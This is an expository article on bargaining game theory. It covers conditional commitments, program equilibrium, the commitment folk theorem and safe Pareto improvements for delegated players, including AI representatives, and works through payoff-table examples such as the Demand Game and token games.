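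Like a policy of ignoring threats, this deters Alice only if she takes it into account. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that Bob chose his policy without letting hers influence it, because he didn't want her to exploit him. Alice may have reasoned the same way. If she has committed to 90 regardless, Bob's policy leads to war about 29% of the time.

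Some writers hope that agents can avoid hasty commitments by being "updateless", meaning they follow the policy they would have chosen before learning anything that weakens their position. DiGiovanni agrees that this could prevent careless mistakes, but two updateless agents that ignore each other's demands still face a game of Chicken with simultaneous moves. DiGiovanni nevertheless expects extreme demands to be unusual, because more agents will accept a fair demand, and thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. The dispute is mainly about whether this is safe to assume.

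### Programs that read each other

The commitments discussed so far have mostly been fixed demands. A conditional commitment is a binding policy whose action depends on the other parties' commitments, such as a shop's promise to match any competitor's advertised price. Game theorists study the most flexible version with program games, in which players simultaneously submit programs that read the other players' programs and then act. If Alice submits program p1 and Bob submits p2, Alice's action is p1(p2) and Bob's is p2(p1). Every program must eventually stop and produce an action.

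The model assumes that programs can read each other perfectly. DiGiovanni and colleagues note that looser versions of this already exist. Countries could pass climate laws whose terms depend on other countries' laws, and blockchain contracts can be written to execute a transaction only if another contract meets certain conditions.

Program games can change the result of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the ordinary game, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In 1984 Preston McAfee described a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. A player who submits anything else makes the other program defect and gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a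 Nash equilibrium of the program game. Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004 under the name program equilibrium, meaning a pair of programs that are best replies to each other.

A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself is fragile, since one extra space in the other player's code would make it defect. Researchers have designed more robust versions that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate. It is also an equilibrium for both players to submit a program that always defects, since neither can gain by switching programs.

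Conditional commitments can also contradict each other. If two shops each promise to sell for $50 less than the other, no pair of prices can satisfy both promises. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) avoids this by making each commitment depend on the other commitment as written, not on the action it leads to. If both shops advertise a price of $500 and each promises to undercut the other's advertised price by $50, both sell at $450.

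### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues use the term "device" for anything that makes a conditional commitment for a player, such as a program, an advertisement or a lawyer known for a certain style. They ask which payoffs are possible in equilibrium when players can choose from a rich enough set of devices.

The answer uses two definitions. A correlated strategy is a probability distribution over the joint outcomes of a game, such as a shared coin toss that decides who gives way. It is individually rational if each player i expects at least its min–max payoff, which is the lowest payoff to which the other player j can hold it when i replies as well as possible:

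u_i(γ) ≥ min over σ_j of max over σ_i of u_i(σ_i, σ_j)

Here γ is the correlated strategy, u_i is player i's expected payoff, and σ_i and σ_j are the players' individual, possibly random, strategies. The theorem states that every finite two-player game has a single set of voluntary devices for which every individually rational correlated strategy has the same payoffs as some Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing devices. "Voluntary" means that each player can still choose any ordinary strategy without making it conditional on the other's device, and that the other's device can't detect which strategy the player chose.

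The proof constructs the devices. Kalai and colleagues illustrate why some randomness is needed with a game in which two players can fight or relinquish:

| | Bob fights | Bob relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Alice relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting is always better for each player, so without commitments both get 2, which is also their min–max payoff. Both would prefer a fair lottery over who relinquishes, which is worth 5 each. To arrange one, each player submits three things:

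1. a contract, which names a correlated strategy (a player can also leave this blank);
2. a number between 0 and 1;
3. a fallback strategy.

If the contracts match, the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole-number part and use the result to draw an outcome from the contract. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. Under a contract in which Alice fights when the result is 0.5 or less, she then fights and Bob relinquishes. If the contracts differ or are blank, both players use their fallback strategies.

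In equilibrium, both players name the same contract, choose their numbers uniformly at random, and choose fallbacks that hold the other player to their min–max payoff. Alice can't influence the lottery by choosing a particular number, because Bob's random number makes every result equally likely. Changing only her fallback has no effect, because fallbacks apply only when the contracts differ. If she names another contract, Bob's fallback holds her to her min–max payoff, and the original contract already gives her at least that much. The same is true for Bob, so neither gains by deviating.

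Tennenholtz's earlier result covered only payoffs that players can reach by randomising independently. In the fighting game, players who randomise independently sometimes both fight or both relinquish, so equal payoffs can be at most 3.125 each.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that commitment can support almost any outcome, but it doesn't determine which one occurs. In the Costly War game, Alice can hold Bob to 0 by demanding the whole territory, and he can do the same to her. If we allow only whole-number demands so that the game is finite, every efficient split is an equilibrium payoff, and so are many wasteful outcomes. Suppose both players sign a contract to fight with 40% probability and otherwise divide the territory equally, which gives each an expected payoff of 10. This is an equilibrium because a player who refuses to sign faces a demand for everything and gets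 at most 0. Both would prefer a contract without the fighting, but neither can bring it about by changing only their own contract.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the players still need to coordinate a great deal. They compare this to an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale happens only if the buyer and the seller sign the same one. They think ordinary conversation would usually be enough to settle on a contract, which is plausible for a house sale but less so when each side gains by committing before the conversation starts.

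Another option is to restrict the available devices so that they produce only efficient or fair outcomes. Xiong (2018), in *Commitment Design*, proves that some commitment protocol can always achieve Pareto efficiency. But the players would still have to agree on a protocol, just as they would on a rule for selecting equilibria.

The original theorem also assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. If a country doesn't know how strong its rival is, it may refuse a reasonable deal because it thinks the rival is bluffing. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) extends the theorem to games with private information, but only for outcomes that give the players no reason to misrepresent what they know. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) adds devices that reveal private information only if the other player's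 device meets certain conditions. It gives sufficient conditions for efficient outcomes without a mediator, and its examples include cases where the ability to disclose unconditionally would not be enough. These results show what is possible in equilibrium, but do not ensure that the players choose matching devices.

### The Scheduling Game

DiGiovanni and colleagues apply subjective equilibrium, in which the players' beliefs may be wrong, to program games. Each player assigns probabilities to the programs the other player might submit and chooses the program with the highest expected payoff under those beliefs.

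Their example is the Scheduling Game, in which Alice's and Bob's AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. Alice prefers slot 1 and Bob prefers slot 2, but both would rather meet in slot 3 than not meet at all.

| | Bob: slot 1 | Bob: slot 2 | Bob: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice: slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice: slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

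Bob might submit a stubborn program that always chooses slot 2, or a flexible one that chooses slot 1 if Alice's program is "always slot 1" and slot 2 otherwise. The flexible program resembles the policy of conceding only to an opponent who insists on the whole territory, and it appeals to Bob for the same reasons.

Suppose Alice thinks Bob will submit the flexible program with probability p and the stubborn one otherwise. If she submits "always slot 1", she gets 3 against the flexible program and 0 against the stubborn one, so her expected payoff is 3p. Any other program gets her at most 1 against either, so she should be stubborn if p is above one third. If Bob reasons about Alice in the same way and reaches the same conclusion, they both submit stubborn programs and never meet.

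Flexibility on both sides doesn't help either. If both players submit flexible programs, neither program finds the stubborn code that would make it give way, so Alice's chooses slot 1 and Bob's chooses slot 2. The choice between these programs has the same difficulty as Chicken:

| | Bob stubborn | Bob flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice stubborn** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Alice flexible** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

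The programs can read each other perfectly, but the players must choose them before either sees what the other has submitted. A player can write a program that responds to the other's code in any way it likes, but it has to decide on those responses in advance. A program that chooses slot 3 when the other program is identical would work only if both players thought to submit it and neither preferred to hold out for more.

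### Why not back down after a clash?

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) considers two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before seeing that the other has done the same. Each could have added a clause that cancels its commitment if the demands turn out to be incompatible. But each may prefer to keep its commitment unconditional, because the other side could demand more if it expected such a clause.

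Suppose that in the Costly War game Alice demands 60 but promises to accept whatever Bob leaves her if their demands clash. If Bob knows about the promise, he can demand all 100 and get it. She could limit the promise to clashes in which Bob demands no more than 60. He would then demand exactly 60, leaving her with 40.

If both demand 60 and both have the limited clause, each backs down and takes the 40 that the other's demand leaves. They avoid war, but 20 units go unclaimed. Alice could then get 60 by removing her clause, because Bob would still back down. Bob could do the same, and if both removed their clauses, they would fight. Each side wants only the other to have the clause. The clause is exploitable because, if only Alice has it, Bob gets 60 by making a demand that conflicts with hers, while a compatible demand would give him only 40.

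## What a safe Pareto improvement is

A bargainer who promises to back down after a clash gives the other side a reason to demand more. An alternative is to leave the demands as they would have been and make the clash less harmful. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). They developed the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021; longer journal version 2022) for players who have someone else bargain for them. These players, or principals, give instructions to representatives, whose judgement they trust but whose decisions they cannot predict.

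### The Demand Game

In the main example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want to annex an almost empty desert with large oil reserves. Each country chooses whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. The rows are Aliceland's options, the columns are Bobbesia's, and Aliceland's payoff comes first.

| | Army, demand | Army, yield | No army, demand | No army, yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
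| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, yield** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **No army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, yield** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries demand the desert with armies, they fight a devastating war. If only one has an army, it invades the other. If neither has one, both can demand the desert without harm. Each country does better with an army whatever the other does, so both raise one. This leaves the four cells in the upper left, which are a version of Chicken.

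Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts. By default, it tells the commission to do whatever is best for its own country. The parliaments don't know what the commissions will do, and they are unable or unwilling to assign probabilities to it. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. The instructions are public and binding, and each parliament can make its instructions depend on the other's.

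The parliaments can improve on the default by giving two new instructions. The commissions must not raise armies, and they must treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. A parliament could enforce the second instruction through the commission's pay. The commissions then act on different payoffs from the ones their countries receive:

| Without armies | Payoffs for the commissions | Payoffs for the countries |
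|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same choice they would have faced with armies, so we can expect them to make the same demands. If those demands would have led to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. Otherwise, the countries get what they would have got anyway.

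A country that disarms alone loses 5, so each parliament makes its instruction conditional. If the other parliament has given the same instruction, the commission plays the new game. Otherwise, it raises an army and demands the desert. A country that gives any other instruction faces an armed demand and gets at most 0. The new game gives it at least 0, so neither country gains by deviating.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove a general version of this for program games in which a program can pass the choice to a representative. Every SPI is the result of some equilibrium of such a game if default play guarantees each player at least its min–max payoff. But other equilibria may exist, so the result doesn't show that players would choose the SPI over every other instruction.

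### The definition

A subset game lets each representative choose from some or all of the original options, and can give the representatives entirely different payoffs. Let Γ be the original game and Γˢ a subset game. Π(Γ) is the outcome that the representatives would reach in Γ, and u gives the principals' own payoffs. Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if, for every player i,

u_i(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u_i(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

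It is strict if at least one player also has a positive probability of getting more. Both sides of the inequality use the principals' original payoffs, so the −3 that the commissions act on in the new game isn't part of the comparison. "Safe" means that no principal does worse than it would have done by default. Aliceland may still end up with 0, but only if it would have got 0 or less anyway.

An improvement in expected payoffs is a weaker guarantee, and it requires probabilities. Suppose each parliament believed that its own country had a 90% chance of getting the desert unopposed and a 10% chance of war. Each would then expect 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 by default. No agreed outcome could give both that much, because no outcome of the game has payoffs that add up to more than 2. Under the SPI, each expects 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. Both parliaments can therefore accept the SPI without resolving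 their disagreement, even though their beliefs cannot both be right.

If the two countries agreed about the probabilities, an ordinary deal would be enough. In the symmetric equilibrium of the armed game, each country makes a demand with probability 1/4, so war breaks out with probability 1/16 and each country's expected payoff is 0.75. Both would gain by agreeing to yield, which would give each a payoff of 1, the same as its expected payoff under the SPI.

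A fixed outcome can also be safe if it is at least as good for everyone as anything that might have happened by default. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) call this a simple SPI in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an example, because by default both players would defect. In the Demand Game, a simple SPI would have to give both countries 2, which is impossible.

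### The argument and its premises

The case for the Demand Game's SPI rests on three premises:

1. Representatives never choose a strictly dominated option, which is one that does worse than some other option whatever the other side does. Removing such an option does not change how they play.
2. Once no strictly dominated options are left, representatives play isomorphic games in the same way.
3. The new game is isomorphic to what remains of the original, and each of its outcomes is at least as good for every principal as the one it replaces.

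Two games are isomorphic if we can match each player's options in one with its options in the other so that

u_i(a) = λ_i · u′_i(Φ(a)) + c_i

for every outcome a and every player i, where Φ(a) is the matching outcome and λ_i is positive. The games may therefore differ in the names of the options and in the scale on which they measure each player's payoffs, but in nothing else.

Game theorists rarely question the removal of strictly dominated options, which no player uses in a Nash equilibrium. But the assumption that representatives will avoid these options becomes implausible if they can do more than choose once. If the commissions could sign a treaty of their own, they might agree not to raise armies. If they met repeatedly, each might stay unarmed so that the other would too. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume that the representatives cannot commit, delegate further or play repeatedly.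 This is a substantial restriction, because the principals must be able to make elaborate commitments while their representatives can make none.

Extending the premise to weakly dominated options, which never do better than some other option and sometimes do worse, would lead to contradictions. A small game shows the problem:

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
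| **Alice plays middle** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Alice plays bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Middle weakly dominates both top and bottom. If we remove top first, right weakly dominates left for Bob, and Alice gets 2. If we remove bottom first, left weakly dominates right, and she gets 1. If we accepted both arguments, Bob could play neither left nor right. With strict dominance, the order of removal doesn't affect the result.

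The premise about isomorphic games is easier to doubt. Focal points depend on names and context, which aren't part of the payoffs. A commission might yield more readily if its head of state had to make the demand in person than if a general made it. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest treating any context that matters as part of the game. This makes the premise easier to defend, but the premise then applies to fewer cases, since two real disputes seldom have the same context.

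The premise also excludes representatives who follow certain fairness norms. In the concert game described earlier, a player who maximises the sum of payoffs chooses Bach. Tripling Bob's payoffs produces an isomorphic game, but the totals are now 7 for Bach and 8 for Stravinsky, so this player switches to Stravinsky. The Demand Game avoids this problem because the commissions' payoffs in the new game are the same as in the armed game.

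The commissions may also not treat a harmless clash like a war. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives have no aims that conflict with their instructions. If the commissions instead care only about what their countries actually get, then without armies each does better by demanding the desert than by yielding: its country gets 1 instead of 0 if the other side demands it, and 2 instead of 1 if the other side yields. Both commissions therefore demand it, and each country gets 1. That is better than war, but if Aliceland's commission would otherwise have won the desert, Aliceland gets 1 instead of 2, so the change is no longer safe. Cutting the commissions' pay after a clash helps only if they mind the loss as much as they would have minded a war.

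Some games are isomorphic in more than one way. For example, Rock–Paper–Scissors is isomorphic to itself if we match rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock. If representatives had to respect every matching, a representative who played rock would also have to play paper. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume only that play respects one of the matchings. The principals don't need to know which one, because if one matching improves every outcome, all of them do.

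The two assumptions about play are consistent with each other. Suppose each representative has a book with one page for every type of game without dominated options, where isomorphic games share a page. Each page lists one option. To play a game, a representative removes the dominated options, finds the page for the reduced game and plays the option listed there. Such representatives satisfy both assumptions, even if their books differ and their demands often clash. Whether human negotiators or AI systems behave like this is an empirical question.

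Anyone who knows the payoffs can check the third premise by comparing the two games outcome by outcome. But the payoffs may be wrong. For example, if a clash between unarmed countries later led to a war worse than −3 for each country, disarming would not be safe.

### Outcome correspondence

Both assumptions about play are beliefs about how the result of one game is related to the result of another. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a relation an outcome correspondence. Let Φ assign to each outcome of Γ a set of outcomes of another game, Γ′. Then

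Γ ∼_Φ Γ′ means that Π(Γ′) ∈ Φ(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

If the representatives would reach outcome a in Γ, then in Γ′ they would reach one of the outcomes in Φ(a). If Φ(a) is empty, they never reach a in Γ.

The argument about the Demand Game links the full game to the new one by chaining two correspondences. The first goes from the full game to the armed game, and assigns every outcome in which both countries have armies to itself and all other outcomes to the empty set. The second goes from the armed game to the new one, and assigns war to the harmless clash and each other outcome to its unarmed counterpart.

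Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if and only if some outcome correspondence Φ from Γ to Γˢ is Pareto-improving, meaning that for every outcome a of Γ, every outcome in Φ(a) is at least as good as a for every principal. If such a correspondence exists, Γˢ is an SPI because its outcome always lies in Φ(a), where a is the outcome of Γ. Conversely, if Γˢ is an SPI, let Φ(a) contain every outcome of Γˢ that is at least as good as a for every principal. When a is the outcome of Γ, the outcome of Γˢ must lie in this set, because otherwise Γˢ would leave some principal worse off.

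Principals therefore don't need probabilities, but they usually need some belief about how play in the two games is related. An exception is a game with one outcome that is better for everyone than all the others. Whatever the principals believe about their representatives, they can order them to produce that outcome.

### Improvements that one side can make alone

In the Demand Game, both countries have to change their instructions, but an SPI can also be unilateral, meaning that only one player restricts its representative's options or changes its payoffs. An example arises in the Complicated Temptation Game, in which Alice and Bob each deploy a robot. Each robot works on project 1 or project 2, and the robots are more effective if they choose the same project. Bob's robot also manages a shared resource, which it can control tightly or leave open. Alice's robot can try to steal the resource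 or refrain. The rows are the options of Alice's robot and the columns are those of Bob's.

| | Project 1, control | Project 2, control | Project 1, open | Project 2, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Project 1, steal** | 2, 4 | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **Project 2, steal** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **Project 1, refrain** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 5 | 3, 2 |
| **Project 2, refrain** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |

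Stealing is always better for Alice than refraining, so Bob's robot controls the resource. That leaves the upper-left cells, where Alice wants both robots to work on project 2 and Bob wants both to work on project 1.

Suppose Alice instructs her robot not to steal. Controlling the resource would then only lower Bob's payoff, so his robot does better by leaving it open. But this instruction alone would also affect the dispute over projects. By default, Alice's robot chooses project 1 if it thinks Bob's robot will do so with a probability above 3/4. With her true payoffs in the lower-right cells, that threshold would fall to 2/3. The robots might then settle on project 1 when they would otherwise have settled on project 2, and Alice would get 3 instead of 4.

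To prevent this, Alice also tells her robot to value the four lower-right outcomes at 2, 1, 1 and 4, as in the original dispute. Bob doesn't have to change anything, because his payoffs for these outcomes are each 1 higher than in the original dispute. The two disputes are now isomorphic, so the robots should settle on the same projects as before. Bob gains 1 whichever projects they choose. Alice gains 2 if her robot works on project 1 while Bob's works on project 2, and 1 otherwise.

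A unilateral SPI is useful mainly to a player who cannot count on the other side simply making the best of her commitment. Suppose only Alice can commit. She could ignore Bob's interests and order her robot to work on project 2 and refrain from stealing. Bob's best reply would give her 5 and him 3. But Bob may have expected 4 from both robots working on project 1, and he may retaliate. In experiments with the ultimatum game, people often end up with an equal split, although in theory a responder who cares only about money would accept almost nothing. Bob may also want a reputation for resisting coercion, whereas a reputation for going along with SPIs would benefit him.

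The idea of changing preferences for strategic reasons is older than SPIs. Amartya Sen (1974) and Werner Raub (1990) used it to explain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Raub's version, as Oesterheld and Conitzer describe it, each player can instruct its representative to prefer cooperating if and only if the other side cooperates. If both do this, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and the only efficient one. If only one does, both still defect. The new preferences are themselves a conditional commitment to cooperate. In an SPI, the players usually commit by other means, such as a contract, and change the representatives' preferences so that the dispute keeps its original structure.

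### Why safe improvements can be hard to find

To find an SPI, the principals first remove all strictly dominated options, which a computer can do quickly. They then match each surviving option with an option of the full game so that every resulting outcome is at least as good as the one it replaces. In the Demand Game, each country has four options, of which two survive. Each country can match its surviving options in 4 × 3 = 12 ways, so the two countries have 144 combinations, including the one that changes nothing. If each country had ten options of which five survived, there would be more than 900 million combinations.

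Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has an SPI of this kind is NP-complete, even with two players, and that the same is true for strict and unilateral SPIs. A proposed matching can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Their proof encodes two networks as payoff tables, so a fast method for finding SPIs would also solve subgraph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether one network appears inside another.

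This describes the worst case. If l of the m options survive the reduction, the search takes a number of steps at most proportional to m^l, which is manageable when l is small. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 games with random payoffs for each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. A standard depth-first search ran in acceptable time and found SPIs of the original kind in about 6.4% of the games. Real disputes may allow SPIs more often, because random payoffs are unlikely to include a harmless version of a damaging conflict. The search also becomes easy if the players can invent options whose results are lotteries over the original outcomes.

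### Comparing games without predicting them

The same reasoning can help anyone who chooses which game other people will play. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, give an example with three versions of Chicken. The first contains an extra option that is strictly dominated. The second is the first without that option. The third is isomorphic to the second but replaces each payoff x with 2x + 4, which is higher than x for every payoff in the example. If the players treat the first game like the second and the second like the third, both do better in the third than in the first, whichever equilibrium they would choose. The person choosing the game might care about only one of the players, or about something else. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore define a safe improvement for any preferences over outcomes, and reserve "safe Pareto improvement"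 for preferences that count a change as better only if no player loses.

Each game can be treated as an unknown whose value is the outcome the players would reach. Each assumption about outcome correspondence rules out some combinations of outcomes for a pair of games. One game is a safe Pareto improvement on another if its outcome is at least as good for every player in every combination that satisfies all the assumptions.

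The assumptions can go beyond dominance and isomorphism. Consider two games in which each player chooses between a high option and a safe one:

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose high | 8, 8 | 9, 8 |
| Alice high, Bob safe | 0, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Alice safe, Bob high | 4, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Both choose safe | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |

The games are not isomorphic, but every change from the first to the second makes the high option more attractive relative to the safe one. So a player who would choose high in the first game would plausibly also choose it in the second. Such judgements let us compare games even when we can't say which equilibrium the players would reach in either.

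With arbitrary assumptions, deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete. A proposed improvement can be refuted by finding one way of playing all the games that satisfies the assumptions and in which the change makes things worse, but confirming it requires ruling out every such case.

Deriving new correspondences step by step, for instance by chaining two together or combining two that link the same pair of games, can miss conclusions that depend on many games at once. Suppose four games each have outcomes numbered 1, 2 and 3, and we assume that no two games end in outcomes with the same number. This is impossible, because there are only three numbers for four games. But any three of the games can satisfy the assumption, so applying rules to only three games at a time never reveals the contradiction.

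Oesterheld and Conitzer also identify a condition under which these rules quickly yield every valid conclusion. The outcomes within each game must be rankable so that whenever a correspondence allows two pairs of outcomes, it also allows the pair that combines the higher-ranked outcome from each game. The assumptions about dominance, isomorphism and making an option more attractive all satisfy this condition, so reasoning from them is easy when the games and the correspondences between them are listed explicitly. The earlier search was hard because principals who can set their representatives' payoffs have an enormous number of games to choose from. That hardness result covered only improvements derivable by simple rules, and the 2025 paper extends it to every improvement that follows from the dominance and isomorphism assumptions.

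### A broader definition

In the original definition, the principals change the game that their representatives play. Oesterheld and Conitzer recognised that other kinds of instructions could also guarantee an improvement, and DiGiovanni and colleagues define an SPI broadly enough to include them. Suppose each player i would have submitted program p_i. A transformation f replaces it with f_i(p_i), and it is an SPI if

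U_i(f(p)) ≥ U_i(p)

for every player i and every pair of programs p = (p_1, p_2), with at least one player doing strictly better for some pair. Here U_i(p) is the payoff that player i gets when the two programs play each other.

For example, two parties who would go to war over a territory could instead accept a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had of winning the war. In the Costly War game, if each side were equally likely to win, the lottery would be worth 50 to each, compared with −50 for war. If their original demands were compatible, nothing would change.

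Oesterheld and Conitzer's SPIs fit this pattern because they replace the instruction to play the original game with an instruction to play a better one. But principals who give their representatives a new game have to assume that the representatives will treat it like the old one. The broader definition doesn't require this assumption when the new programs can work out what the old ones would have done and improve on that result, although the programs must be able to read each other.

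Sauerberg and Oesterheld define an SPI more narrowly, as a game that is isomorphic to the original once dominated options are removed from both, with each outcome better than the corresponding outcome in the original. This makes an SPI easier to recognise, because the definition no longer depends on assumptions about how anyone will play. Those assumptions are still needed to explain why the players should want the SPI.

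The broader definition also leaves open how f affects players' incentives when they choose their programs, because it compares f(p) with p for the same original programs. If clashes become harmless, a player might submit a more aggressive program. In the Demand Game, the parliaments guard against this by telling their commissions to treat a harmless clash as if it were a war. A lottery that replaces war has no such safeguard unless the players add one.

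## Making safe improvements available in more games

The SPI in the Demand Game requires a commitment that is hard to make credible. Each parliament has to show that its commission really treats a harmless clash as if it were a war, so others must be able to see how the commission makes its decisions. Leaders who bargain for themselves can hardly prove what goes on in their own minds. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore study SPIs that rely only on promises that others can check by watching what the players do. Courts can enforce such promises, and a player who breaks one can lose its reputation. The players also don't need representatives.

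### Giving up options

The simplest such promise is disarmament, a commitment not to take certain actions. In one example, Alice and Bob negotiate a contract, and each makes a low, medium or high demand. Alice is a lawyer and can hide loopholes in the fine print. Bob can insist on a simple contract, which limits the damage from loopholes but makes the deal less flexible. Loopholes always benefit Alice, so by default she uses them and Bob insists on a simple contract. If she publicly promises their friends that she won't use loopholes, Bob can accept a complicated contract. Each cell shows the payoffs before and after her promise:

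| | Bob low | Bob medium | Bob high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice low** | 3, 3 → 4, 4 | 3, 4 → 4, 5 | 2, 6 → 3, 7 |
| **Alice medium** | 4, 3 → 5, 4 | 4, 4 → 5, 5 | 1, 1 → 2, 2 |
| **Alice high** | 6, 2 → 7, 3 | 1, 1 → 2, 2 | 1, 1 → 2, 2 |

Every payoff rises by 1, so the dispute over demands keeps its structure. With these exact numbers, Bob is indifferent between simple and complicated contracts once the loopholes are gone. The argument therefore works only if a complicated contract is slightly better for him.

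Disarmament SPIs can be hard to find because players can only remove options, and the remaining game must happen to have the right structure. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete, even if only one player disarms. Checking a particular proposal can also be hard, because it requires working out whether the remaining game is the old one with its options renamed. This is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure, which researchers believe is easier than NP-complete problems but too hard for computers to always solve quickly.

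Alice can safely disarm alone in the contract example, but a country that disarms first may be attacked. Deng and Conitzer (2017), in *Disarmament Games*, study players who take turns giving up options. Their example adds a painful option to the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob plays painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0.1, 0 |
| **Alice defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
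| **Alice plays painful** | 0, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

By default, Alice and Bob both defect and get 1 each. Suppose Alice gives up the option to defect. If Bob keeps it, he will defect, and her best reply is the painful option, which gives each of them 0.5. If he gives it up too, both cooperate and get 3 each, so he has a reason to follow her. Without the painful option, he could defect against her and get 4.

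In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the players can instead gradually lower the highest probability with which each may defect. If the process might end after any step, neither player knows which step is the last. Deng and Conitzer prove that if a pair of payoffs is feasible and gives each player more than it can guarantee itself, this kind of disarmament can give both players at least that much. Like the commitment folk theorem, this result doesn't determine which payoffs they will choose. In practice, as *Disarmament Games With Resource* points out, countries usually give up a resource rather than a strategy, and so lose every strategy that needs that resource.

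### Token games

In a token game, players choose among meaningless labels and are bound to take real actions that depend on the result. The full version of the seaway dispute shows how this can help. Each country can claim either the disputed part or the whole seaway, including the other's territory. If only one country claims the whole seaway, it gets −10 because of international outrage, and the other gets 10. By default, neither country makes the larger claim. But if both made it and only one sent its navy, that country would get 8 and the other −1. Their total of 7 is higher than any total they can reach by claiming only the disputed part.

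Each country writes "navy" or "announce" on a piece of paper, and both reveal their papers at once. They then act as follows:

| Labels | What the countries do | Payoffs | Default payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "announce" | 20%: both announce partial claims. 80%: both make full claims, and a coin toss decides who sends its navy | 3.2, 3.2 | 2, 2 |
| Only Alice "navy" | Both make full claims. Alice sends her navy with probability 2/3, otherwise Bob sends his | 5, 2 | 5, 0 |
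| Only Bob "navy" | The same with the roles reversed | 2, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Both "navy" | 50%: both announce partial claims. 50%: they fight over the disputed part | −4, −4 | −10, −10 |

Every payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2, so the token game is isomorphic to the original dispute. If the countries play it as they would have played the original, neither does worse. Anyone can check the papers, the random draw and the actions that follow.

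The guarantee applies to payoffs averaged over the draw. If only Alice writes "navy", she gets 8 or −1, although she would have got 5 for certain by default. Players can avoid this risk by linking each pair of labels to a single real outcome, but then fewer games have an SPI.

Whether a token game can help depends mainly on how many efficient outcomes survive once the players remove dominated options. Because the two games must be isomorphic, each player's new payoff is mv + b, where v is the old payoff and m is positive. An efficient outcome has to keep its payoffs, because improving it for one player would harm another. In a two-player game, if two efficient outcomes with different payoffs survive, two of each player's payoffs are fixed, which forces m = 1 and b = 0, so no payoff can change. If no efficient outcome survives, there is always an SPI, since every payoff can move a little towards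 the player's best one. If the surviving efficient outcomes all have the same payoffs, an SPI sometimes exists, but not when both players also have higher and lower payoffs elsewhere, because any change in m would lower the payoffs on one side of the fixed one.

Plain Chicken has two efficient outcomes and the Costly War game has many, so neither has an SPI of this kind. The seaway dispute has such an SPI because the full claims offer better outcomes that the countries would never reach by default. When lotteries are allowed, a linear program, a standard and fast type of calculation, can determine whether a game with any number of players has a token game SPI.

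### Starting from what the players would have done

If players can credibly reveal how they would have played, they can agree on a better outcome for each default outcome, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld call default-remapping. If all players can do this, an SPI exists whenever any surviving outcome is inefficient. In the Costly War game, for example, a contract could replace the war that follows demands of 60 and 70 with a 45–55 split and leave the outcomes of compatible demands unchanged. As with the broader definition of an SPI, this doesn't depend on how the players treat isomorphic games.

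A single player can sometimes use the same method. In the Complicated Temptation Game, Alice could promise that her robot won't steal and will work on whichever project it would have chosen by default. Deciding whether such a one-sided SPI exists is NP-hard.
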